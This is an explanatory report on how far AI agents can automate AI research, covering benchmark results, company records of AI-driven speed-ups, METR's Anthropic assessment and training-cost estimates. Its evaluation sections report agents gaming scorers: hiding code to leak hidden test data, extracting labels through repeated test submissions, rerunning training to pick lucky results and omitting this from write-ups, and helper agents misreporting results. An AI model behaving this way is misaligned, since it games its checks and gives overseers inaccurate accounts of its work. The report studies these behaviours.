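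Judging is the decision people handed over most completely, because a program can compare two numbers unattended. They are still involved in what happens afterwards. When AlphaEvolve proposed a simpler circuit for one of Google's chips, the chip's designers checked that it was correct before adding it to the design. People may also have to do the work the loop saved when they release the result. Srikanth and colleagues write that their evolved agents are complex and hard to interpret, and that they can't tell which parts matter and which are left over from earlier steps, which makes the agents harder to put into a product.

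## Tests of AI agents on AI research

Search loops such as AIDE² and autoresearch show how far an agent can raise a score that somebody else defined. A model that built its successor unaided would also have to decide what to try, what evidence would settle a question and when to give up, as researchers do. Several groups have therefore given agents research tasks and compared the results with people's work. The tasks range from speeding up a given program to answering the question behind an unpublished paper. Agents mostly did worse on more open-ended tasks, but the human work they had to match was also harder on those tasks.

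### Goal and scorer fixed

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks for the code to run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. The model works in the same kind of loop as autoresearch. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would make it 4 times faster in four to eight hours.

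The figure of 52 depends on how slow the starting code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more reliable, because they all had the same task. The human figure shows what one person can do in a working day, and Anthropic doesn't estimate how far the same person would get in a month.

OpenAI combines several tests into one number, which it calls the RSI Index, for recursive self-improvement. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the announcement of a model family released in July, the flagship model Sol scores 57.9% and the older GPT-5.5 scores 41.7%. Terra is a cheaper model from the same family as Sol:

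| Test | Task | GPT-5.5 | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research debugging | Find real bugs in OpenAI's own experiments | 50.0% | 67.8% | 68.3% |
| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level code for OpenAI's own hardware | 29.3% | 49.2% | 61.1% |
| NanoGPT | Cut the training time of a small language model | 2.65% | 14.5% | 9.69% |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve an open model on a benchmark in five hours | 38.8% | 51.5% | 50.3% |
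| RSI Index | | 41.7% | 56.3% | 57.9% |

OpenAI doesn't disclose how it combines the four scores into the index. A plain average would be 47.3% for Sol and 30.2% for GPT-5.5, well below the published figures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fifth test, based on machine learning competitions, but a plain average of all five doesn't match the published figures either, because the family's smallest model would have to score 105% on the fifth. The announcement gives no human score for the index, so Sol's 57.9% shows little more than that it is better than GPT-5.5 at these tasks.

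The system card does give a human score for NanoGPT. The score is the share of the original training time that the agent removes:

score = (original time − new time) / original time

Sol's score of 9.69% means that training runs about 1.1 times as fast. The best human solution scores 72.38%, or 3.6 times as fast, and a 52-fold speed-up would score 98% on the same scale. Anthropic's model is therefore far ahead of its human baseline while OpenAI's is far behind, although the tasks sound nearly the same. Much of the difference probably comes from the starting code and the choice of human baseline. The best known solution to a popular problem is much harder to beat than what one person can do in a working day.

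OpenAI adds that NanoGPT is a small task and that results on it don't show that a model could design or run the training of a frontier model. The company places the whole GPT-5.6 family below its "High" threshold for self-improvement.

Agents may also cheat when a fixed scorer grades their work. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task Sol can complete, and found that the result depended heavily on how it treated cheating. It caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same harness. In some attempts, Sol hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal information about a hidden test. METR didn't consider its measurement robust. According to OpenAI's summary, METR judged from other evidence that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

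People outside the big companies have run similar tests. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test of whether agents can do post-training by themselves, and OpenAI's post-training test is a shortened version of it. In August, Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, reported that Claude Opus 5 scored 34.1% on the full version and Claude Fable 5 scored 41.8%. Opus 5 scored 44.7% in Locus, a research harness built by the company Intology. The gain from using Locus was 10.6 percentage points, compared with 7.7 from switching to Fable 5.

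Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents try to reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model. The baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. The agents had no internet access, because agents in earlier experiments had struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps from concentrating too much on other people's published changes. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models. They chose better experiments, ran them more carefully and interpreted noisy results better. But no agent found a fundamentally new method.

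*Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested agents on training an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. Fable 5 beat the best known solution and also gamed the rules.

### Method open

In Anthropic's study of weak supervisors, people fixed the problem and the scorer but left the method to the agents. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe the set-up. A model with half a billion weights judged which of two chat replies was better, and often got it wrong. The task was to train a model with 4 billion weights using only these unreliable labels, and to make it as accurate as if it had learned from correct ones. The score is the share of the gap that a method closes:

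share closed = (result − weak model's score) / (ceiling − weak model's score)

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct answers. If the weak model scored 60% and the ceiling were 80%, closing 23% of the gap would give a score of 64.6%, and closing 97% would give 79.4%.

Two of the researchers reached the 23% by tuning four known methods for seven days. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached the 97% in five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total, at roughly $22 an hour. That is about seven times the 112 hours the two researchers would have worked at eight hours a day.

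The researchers also helped the agents with ideas by giving each one a different, loosely worded direction to explore. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, and their best score was lower. But agents did worse with a detailed, fixed workflow than with none.

The agents could submit answers as often as they liked and got a score on the test set each time. Some of them tried many random seeds and kept whichever happened to score best. Others worked out the correct labels by changing their answer to a single test question and checking whether the score rose. In a coding version of the task, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge, which made both models irrelevant. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and patching the environment led to new ones.

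The 97% is probably too high, for the same reason that the best of 700 changes looks better than it is. Tests of the agents' ideas on mathematics and coding data not used in the search are better evidence. The best idea worked on both, and another worked on mathematics but failed on code.

Wen and colleagues then tried one of the ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The result improved by 0.5 points, within the noise. They suspect they extracted the larger model's own opinions too crudely. The idea also wasn't the best one from the original experiment, where it closed 78% of the gap. Still, a method that works on a small model in a test environment may exploit something peculiar to that model or its data.

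The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could match a recent human invention. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and had to develop a new post-training method that beat a strong existing one. The human invention used for comparison was SDPO, a form of self-distillation in which a model learns from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

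On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method slowed training, and at equal training time the part of it that followed the rules achieved only 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance.

Both models knowingly made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs and picking the best. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up didn't mention its repeats. Anyone who delegated research to these agents would have to check every result, which would reduce the time saved.

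The agents had trouble both coming up with the idea and implementing it. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably been trained on text about SDPO. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO without saying so, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts did as well as the original.

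### The agents decide what counts as an answer

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents without a numerical score. It gave them the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when tables of data have shifted away from what a model expects. The researchers who wrote the two papers worded the questions without hinting at a promising approach, and later graded the agents' papers as they would any submission.

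The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and further credit for GPUs. They did all the engineering, reviewed the literature, repaired GPU machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. People fixed one bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. The agents did better than most of the researchers' colleagues had predicted. Nine out of eleven had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

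The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The original authors found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ones. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, treated failure on those datasets as a refutation, and moved on to something less ambitious. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches in fourteen hours, dropped them all, and wrote a paper arguing that no good detector of this kind was possible, though it still had 110 hours left. The instructions required each agent to submit something, which may have encouraged a paper about a negative result.

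The agents also had a critic, a separate copy of the model that read each draft as a conference reviewer would. In about fifteen rounds it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the points that the human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats. They could have started again, but they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

If such a critic can tell good research from bad, developers could use its judgments as a reward in training, which would make open-ended research more like the tasks agents already do well. But this critic was tested only on bad papers, so one that rejected everything would have done just as well.

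Kirgis and colleagues found no significant score-gaming. The agents made more exciting claims at first, but dropped them when the evidence didn't support them. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent caught each case. Perhaps the agents in Epoch AI's test behaved worse because they were trying to raise a score.

A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness failed in much the same way, except that Sol used up its $3,000 in just over two days. This makes the harness a less likely explanation for the failure. But the sample is only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and could compare them with their own approach. The core team also discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

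### The 129 detours

Anthropic has tested a smaller open decision, what to do next. It looked through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. Various Claude models read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the human's was better. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's step better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%.

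The selection of cases favours the models. Anthropic chose the moments because the human's step had turned out badly, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of looking better. Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like comparison. It also ran the same test on 127 moments when the human's step had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time.

The two figures allow a rough estimate for ordinary work. Suppose that a share f of all decisions are detours and the rest are strong, and that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview. It would then win

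0.64 × f + 0.20 × (1 − f)

of the time. If one decision in ten is a detour, that comes to about 24%. The model would win more than half the time only if detours made up over 68% of the decisions, which would be a remarkable rate for professional researchers. The rise from 51% to 64% tells us more, because both models faced the same 129 moments, although the judge was also a Claude model and may share its relatives' taste.

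### Why the results differ

A quick, reliable score can make up for much of an agent's poor judgement. An agent that sees the running time after every change can try hundreds of ideas and keep the few good ones. Without a score, it has to decide whether an idea has failed or the experiment was too small to tell, and Kirgis's agents usually decided too early.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Wen's agents and Epoch AI's agents both chose their own methods and both worked towards a number. What people had done on the same problem differed a great deal:

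| Test | Feedback during the work | Human work to match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's faster code | Running time of each version | One person, four to eight hours | 52 times faster, against 4 |
| Wen and colleagues | Score for each submission | Two people, a week of tuning known methods | 97% of the gap, against 23% |
| Owen and Bye | The agents' own training runs | A new method, good enough to publish | 15% of the gain at best |
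| Kirgis and colleagues | Comments from AI reviewers | A conference paper, after months of work | Two rejections |

From the first row to the last, the tasks become more open and the human work gets harder to match, so these tests can't separate the two effects. Epoch AI also picked SDPO after it had succeeded. Most attempts by people to invent a training method presumably fail, so the fair comparison would be with human teams that had the same 3,000 GPU-hours and didn't know the answer. The time and compute each attempt takes also matter. Wen's team chose models small enough to fine-tune in under two hours.

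The tests also used different models. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so its failure in Epoch AI's test may not reflect what the company's best models could do internally. However, Fable 5 did very well in Prime Intellect's contest.

There is less evidence on the models released since. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others in November on tasks taken from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch AI's standard for its employees. These were general tasks at a research organisation, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI research. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, reports that Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists its thresholds for accelerating and automating machine learning research as not reached, but this is Google's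 own assessment.

Nearly all of these experiments are tiny compared with the training of a frontier model. OpenRSI, a research project, has previewed tasks that would give an agent up to 20,864 hours on an H100 chip per run, over 4,000 times as much as OpenAI allows per task in its post-training test. At that scale, an agent could no longer try hundreds of bad ideas, so its judgement about which experiment to run would matter much more.

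## Records from inside AI companies

The agents in the controlled research tests mostly worked on small models, under conditions that researchers set. AI companies also use agents to develop their products, and some publish figures on this work. These records cover the development of frontier models, but the companies choose what to release.

Most of the published figures are about how much AI speeds up the development of AI, not how much it directs that development by choosing goals and deciding which results to trust. The two are easy to confuse, but a company could double its pace while people still made every important decision.

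### Code and productivity at Anthropic

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

Code per engineer at Anthropic was flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose in 2025 once Claude could run code as well as suggest it. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. For example, in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person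 would have needed four years to do this. The company would hardly have assigned an engineer to those errors for that long, so the estimate overstates the time saved.

Claude also handles vaguer assignments than it used to. Its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, as judged by another copy of Claude, reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade had started to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer chose this problem for Claude and gave it a little text and access to the computers. Claude chose which tests to run. It tried one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic says this would normally take two to three days.

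In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Claude Mythos Preview let people produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a fourfold speed-up very unlikely under a strict definition, in which the company would be equally happy to have no AI if its employees did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast.

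People are bad at judging how much AI affects their own work. METR (2026), in its own survey of AI use, cites a study from early 2025 in which participants overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR (2026) also objected to an earlier Anthropic staff survey, which the company used as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Surveys like these are weak evidence, whether a company uses them to show that AI does a lot or a little.

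All these figures are Anthropic's own. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited them and that they appeared days after the company filed to go public.

Anthropic makes more modest claims about Claude's ability to set direction. It writes that "humans supply the goal, but they no longer need to supply the method", and that large gaps remain in Claude's judgement about which goals to choose. People still review code, which has become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much of it. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change first. Anthropic calculated that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chatbot site.

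### OpenAI and Google

In February 2026, OpenAI called GPT-5.3-Codex its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself". The team had used early versions of the model to debug its training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Engineers decided what to use these versions for, and the versions helped them produce a later one but did not rewrite their own weights.

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the goal of an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. The two titles roughly match the two claims. An intern speeds up research that someone else has chosen, while a researcher can take on a large project without that direction.

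Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. The share has presumably risen a lot since. AlphaEvolve's reduction in Gemini's training time is more informative about AI development, because Google measured it in the training process. People chose which operation to speed up in that case too.

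### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, an outside evaluator, visited Anthropic and examined its internal records for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is about how much faster the company's models are improving, and why. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the visit lasted eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and occupied the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time evaluators. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

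Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, as Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes, and METR wrote that 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate wouldn't have surprised it. Its estimates from benchmarks vary almost as much:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, relative to the earlier rate |
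|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

These numbers come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because it stops registering improvement once models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI's method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and looks for the values that best reproduce the known results through the formula

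expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model with C = 3 scores 95% on an easy benchmark (D = 0) and 50% on a hard one (D = 3). A successor with C = 5 scores 99% and 88%. The easy benchmark score barely rose, but both results fit a capability gain of 2. If the model before these had C = 2 and the releases were a year apart, capability would have risen by 1 in the first year and by 2 in the second, so the rate of progress would have doubled.

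The jump from 50% to 88% equals a gain of 2 only if the formula has the right shape. If most of the hard benchmark's questions were nearly equally difficult, a smaller gain in capability could produce the same jump. The estimate is therefore very sensitive to assumptions about how difficulty is distributed, and according to METR, most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The 95% interval covers only the error in each model's score, not this uncertainty, so the range of 1.1 to 2.9 is the better guide.

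METR gives two possible explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's scores before the break may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Unreleased models make it harder to believe that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. One could argue this from public models alone, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The most recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR dated each unreleased model by when most Anthropic employees got access to it, but did not try the models itself.

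### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the increase over the old rate, AI supplies 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and without AI Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

METR reached the 80% by judgement, using interviews and internal data rather than a formula, and it calls that judgement substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and it thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to implement and now try far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

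Readers can't check this part because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold information that could help its competitors go faster. Publishing everything might not settle the matter, since METR writes that much of the redacted evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations".

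Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work.

The public had little information before METR's visit. Brinsa recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. In a private version that METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator. The public wording was accurate, but "about 2" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thinks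 it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Two objections to the 80% rely on public information. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI's models had a similar break in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models and their rate of improvement roughly doubled. Nobody credited coding agents, which weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, also by about a factor of two. Their speedup may therefore be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year later.

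This fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. METR differs on what keeps the pace high now, but most of its reasons are redacted. Future data could help decide between the two explanations, because a one-time change in training method should leave progress at about double the old rate, whereas help from ever better models should keep raising the rate.

The other objection is about chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

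software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. If labour and compute both double, labour multiplies progress by 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 and compute multiplies it by 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37, so progress doubles. Labour's share is 55% on a logarithmic scale, and AI's share is smaller than that if new employees did some of the extra work. Tadepalli estimates AI's share at below 50%. METR excluded faster growth in training compute, which is different from compute for experiments.

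The extra chips shouldn't necessarily count against AI, though. If Anthropic bought them because agents could set up more experiments than its old chips could run, then part of the chips' contribution also depends on AI. There may be no single right answer to what share of the credit AI deserves, just as one can't say what share of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

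OpenAI has published a different measure of progress for its own models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist argues that developers should track how well their models predict text after pretraining, the main phase of training, and should base shared safety limits partly on this measure. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the measure, called loss, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to each correct next token, so a lower loss is better. If a model gives one correct token a probability of 0.5 and another 0.8, the two values are 0.69 and 0.22, and the loss is their average, 0.46.

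*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If a model gave a token a probability of 0.50, a model a year later would give it about 0.51 at the earlier rate and about 0.58 at the recent rate.

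The steep line covers less than a year, and there are several possible reasons for the break:

- **Delayed human work.** gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, writes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the curve shows a backlog clearing.
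- **The test itself.** The set of held-out code is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also raises the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens were longer, each would be harder to predict, which would hide some of the earlier progress and make the first line too flat.
- **Help from AI.** Agents may have found better training methods or implemented people's ideas faster.

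The loss record can't separate the first reason from the third, because it measures results and not who produced them. Mowshowitz reads the scores as hardly improving between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with gains starting at GPT-5.3. OpenAI says GPT-5.3-Codex helped to create itself, but that can't explain why its pretraining went well, because even early versions of the model existed only after pretraining. Earlier models could have helped, but Pachocki says an avalanche of AI-made advances in pretraining could come in the future, as early as 2027.

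Pretraining is also only part of what makes a model good. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. OpenAI's models improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025 while their loss hardly changed. The reverse may be happening now, since broader capability indexes don't show the same break in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in December that the discrepancy arises because models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

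### Who decides at each step

These records allow a rough answer for each step in making a frontier model:

| Step | Who decides, as far as the records show |
|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | People. Anthropic reports large gaps in Claude's judgement here |
| Building the scorer | Mostly people, though a Claude judge grades coding sessions |
| Granting compute | Presumably people |
| Proposing experiments | People for the most part, with a growing share from agents |
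| Writing the code | Agents, for most of it at Anthropic, under an engineer's direction |
| Reviewing the code | An automated reviewer, then people |
| Running the main training | People, with agents that find and fix faults |
| Judging the result | People, often with analysis by agents |
| Releasing the model | Presumably people |

The companies' figures provide little information about the steps marked "presumably". The entry on experiments relies partly on an Anthropic employee, who said that currently "humans have ideas" and models implement and test them much faster than before. Bot Mutiny reports METR's broader finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

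So the records support the claim about speed and give little support to the claim about direction. The two are connected, however, because people's decisions take up a growing share of the time as everything else gets faster. Anthropic refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share f of a project stays at the old speed and the rest goes s times as fast, the whole project goes

1 / (f + (1 − f) / s)

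times as fast. Suppose that directing the work takes 10% of a project's time and agents do the rest 12 times as fast. The project then goes 5.7 times as fast, and directing it takes up 57% of the time that is left. Even infinitely fast agents couldn't get past a factor of 10 while people directed at their old speed. A company in a race will notice this, and it gives managers a reason to delegate decisions before they are sure that agents make them well.

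### Whether agents will soon direct the work

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) makes the most detailed argument that full automation could come soon. Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

If training compute contributes c to yearly progress and better software contributes s, the total is c + s. For the total to double while c stays the same, software has to contribute 2(c + s) − c = c + 2s, which is 2 + c/s times as much as before. This multiple is 3 if the two used to contribute equally and 2.5 if compute contributed half as much as software. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

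Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the compute for experiments doesn't grow faster, progress rises with the square root of labour, so making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises the figure to perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff voted with emoji in informal Slack polls in October on how much the best internal model sped them up, and their average answer was that it made them about 12 times as fast.

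The agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive than it looks, because METR treats the polls as very loose evidence and Tadepalli's objection applies to the other figure. If compute for experiments had doubled relative to its old trend, the 9 in Cotra's calculation would fall to 4.5.

Still, progress has been faster than some people expected. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead research there by mid-2027. Anthropic adds that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well.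 On this view, further progress doesn't require a model that is exceptionally good at choosing problems.

The extrapolations assume that judgement will improve at the same rate as execution, but there is much less evidence for that. METR's main figure covers well-specified tasks, where somebody has already decided what counts as a good answer. Kirgis's agents had to decide that themselves, and although they did all the engineering, reviewers rejected both papers they wrote. A sceptic can accept every number in METR's assessment and still regard the systems as very good tools.

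In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) now considers it much more likely that AI will soon do all of AI research, but only moderately more likely that progress will then keep accelerating without additional chips. The doubling at Anthropic refutes the strongest version of the view that a shortage of compute makes extra labour nearly useless. A shortage could still begin to matter later, or the best new methods could work only at larger scales of training. In either case, agents could direct the research and still have to wait for hardware.

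## Training costs and the approval of runs

The high cost of training a frontier model is a good reason to expect that people will control the largest training runs for as long as they control the money. Even if a model proposes a successor, someone has to pay for the chips. This common argument is weak for small changes to an existing model, some of which cost a few dollars or less, and even weaker if an agent already has its own budget.

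### The price of a large run

Two numbers are enough for a rough estimate of the computation in a training run: how many weights each token passes through, and how many tokens there are. When the network processes a token, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Training then works backwards through the network to find the gradients, at a cost of about 4 more operations per weight. Two of these trace the error back to the layer before, and the other two give the gradient for the weight itself. So

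operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The formula leaves out the computation of match scores in attention, which adds to the total when texts are long. It also counts only active weights. Many current models send each token through a small part of the network, and the other weights take up memory but need hardly any computation.

Take a model with 100 billion active weights that trains on 20 trillion tokens:

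1. The run needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.
2. If a chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that is 3 × 10¹⁰ seconds of work for one chip, or 8.3 million chip-hours.
3. On 10,000 chips, the run takes about 35 days.
4. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $17 million.

Two developers have published enough to check this kind of estimate, Meta for the largest Llama 3.1 model and DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V3, both in 2024:

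| Model | Active weights | Tokens | Chip-hours by the formula | Chip-hours reported | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.3 million | 2.7 million | $5 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 26.3 million | 30.8 million | $62 million |

Both runs took about 17% more chip time than the formula predicts, which is close for such a simple rule. Frontier runs have grown since. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 40 times the computation in the example, and cost about half a billion dollars. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of the most expensive runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost would pass $1 billion in 2027.

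The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a model. DeepSeek's much-quoted figure of $5.6 million left out earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and training. It also estimated that the final runs of released models accounted for a minority of that $5 billion. Most of the rest presumably went to experiments, each far smaller than a final run.

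Cost gives people some control over large training runs. A run like the one in the example needs 10,000 chips in one place, connected by a fast network, for five weeks. If each chip costs $40,000, including its share of the servers and cables, buying the cluster costs $400 million. Using it for a month takes it away from other projects, so someone has to rank the projects and answer for the choice.

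But a run that is expensive for an outsider can be a small expense for the company. *AI #192* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a new $63 billion debt deal for Anthropic to pay for TPUs, Google's AI chips. That is more than 3,700 times the cost of the $17 million run. Companies usually let junior managers approve small expenses, and they could let software do it too.

### Cheap changes to weights

Most changes to weights take very little computation by comparison. Fine-tuning a model with 8 billion weights on 3 million tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or six minutes on one chip at the speed assumed above. Small jobs use chips less efficiently, but even at a tenth of that speed, the job takes an hour and costs $2.

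Training an adapter takes even less compute and memory. Since the original weights don't change, the program can skip most of their gradients, which cuts the operations per weight from 6 to about 4, and it needs no optimiser state for them. Direct edits like those Qwen3.5-27B made to itself involve no training, only some test runs.

Large models are also cheap to adjust. For the model with 100 billion active weights, fine-tuning on 10 million tokens would take about 4 chip-hours and cost $8, two million times less than its main training. The job would have to be spread across many chips to fit into memory, so it would need access to a cluster, but only for a few minutes.

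A small training run can be important. DeepSeek later reported that turning V3 into its reasoning model R1 cost $294,000, about a twentieth of what V3 had cost. SEAL, in which a model learned to write its own training data, took six hours on two chips per round, or $24 at the same price of $2 per chip-hour.

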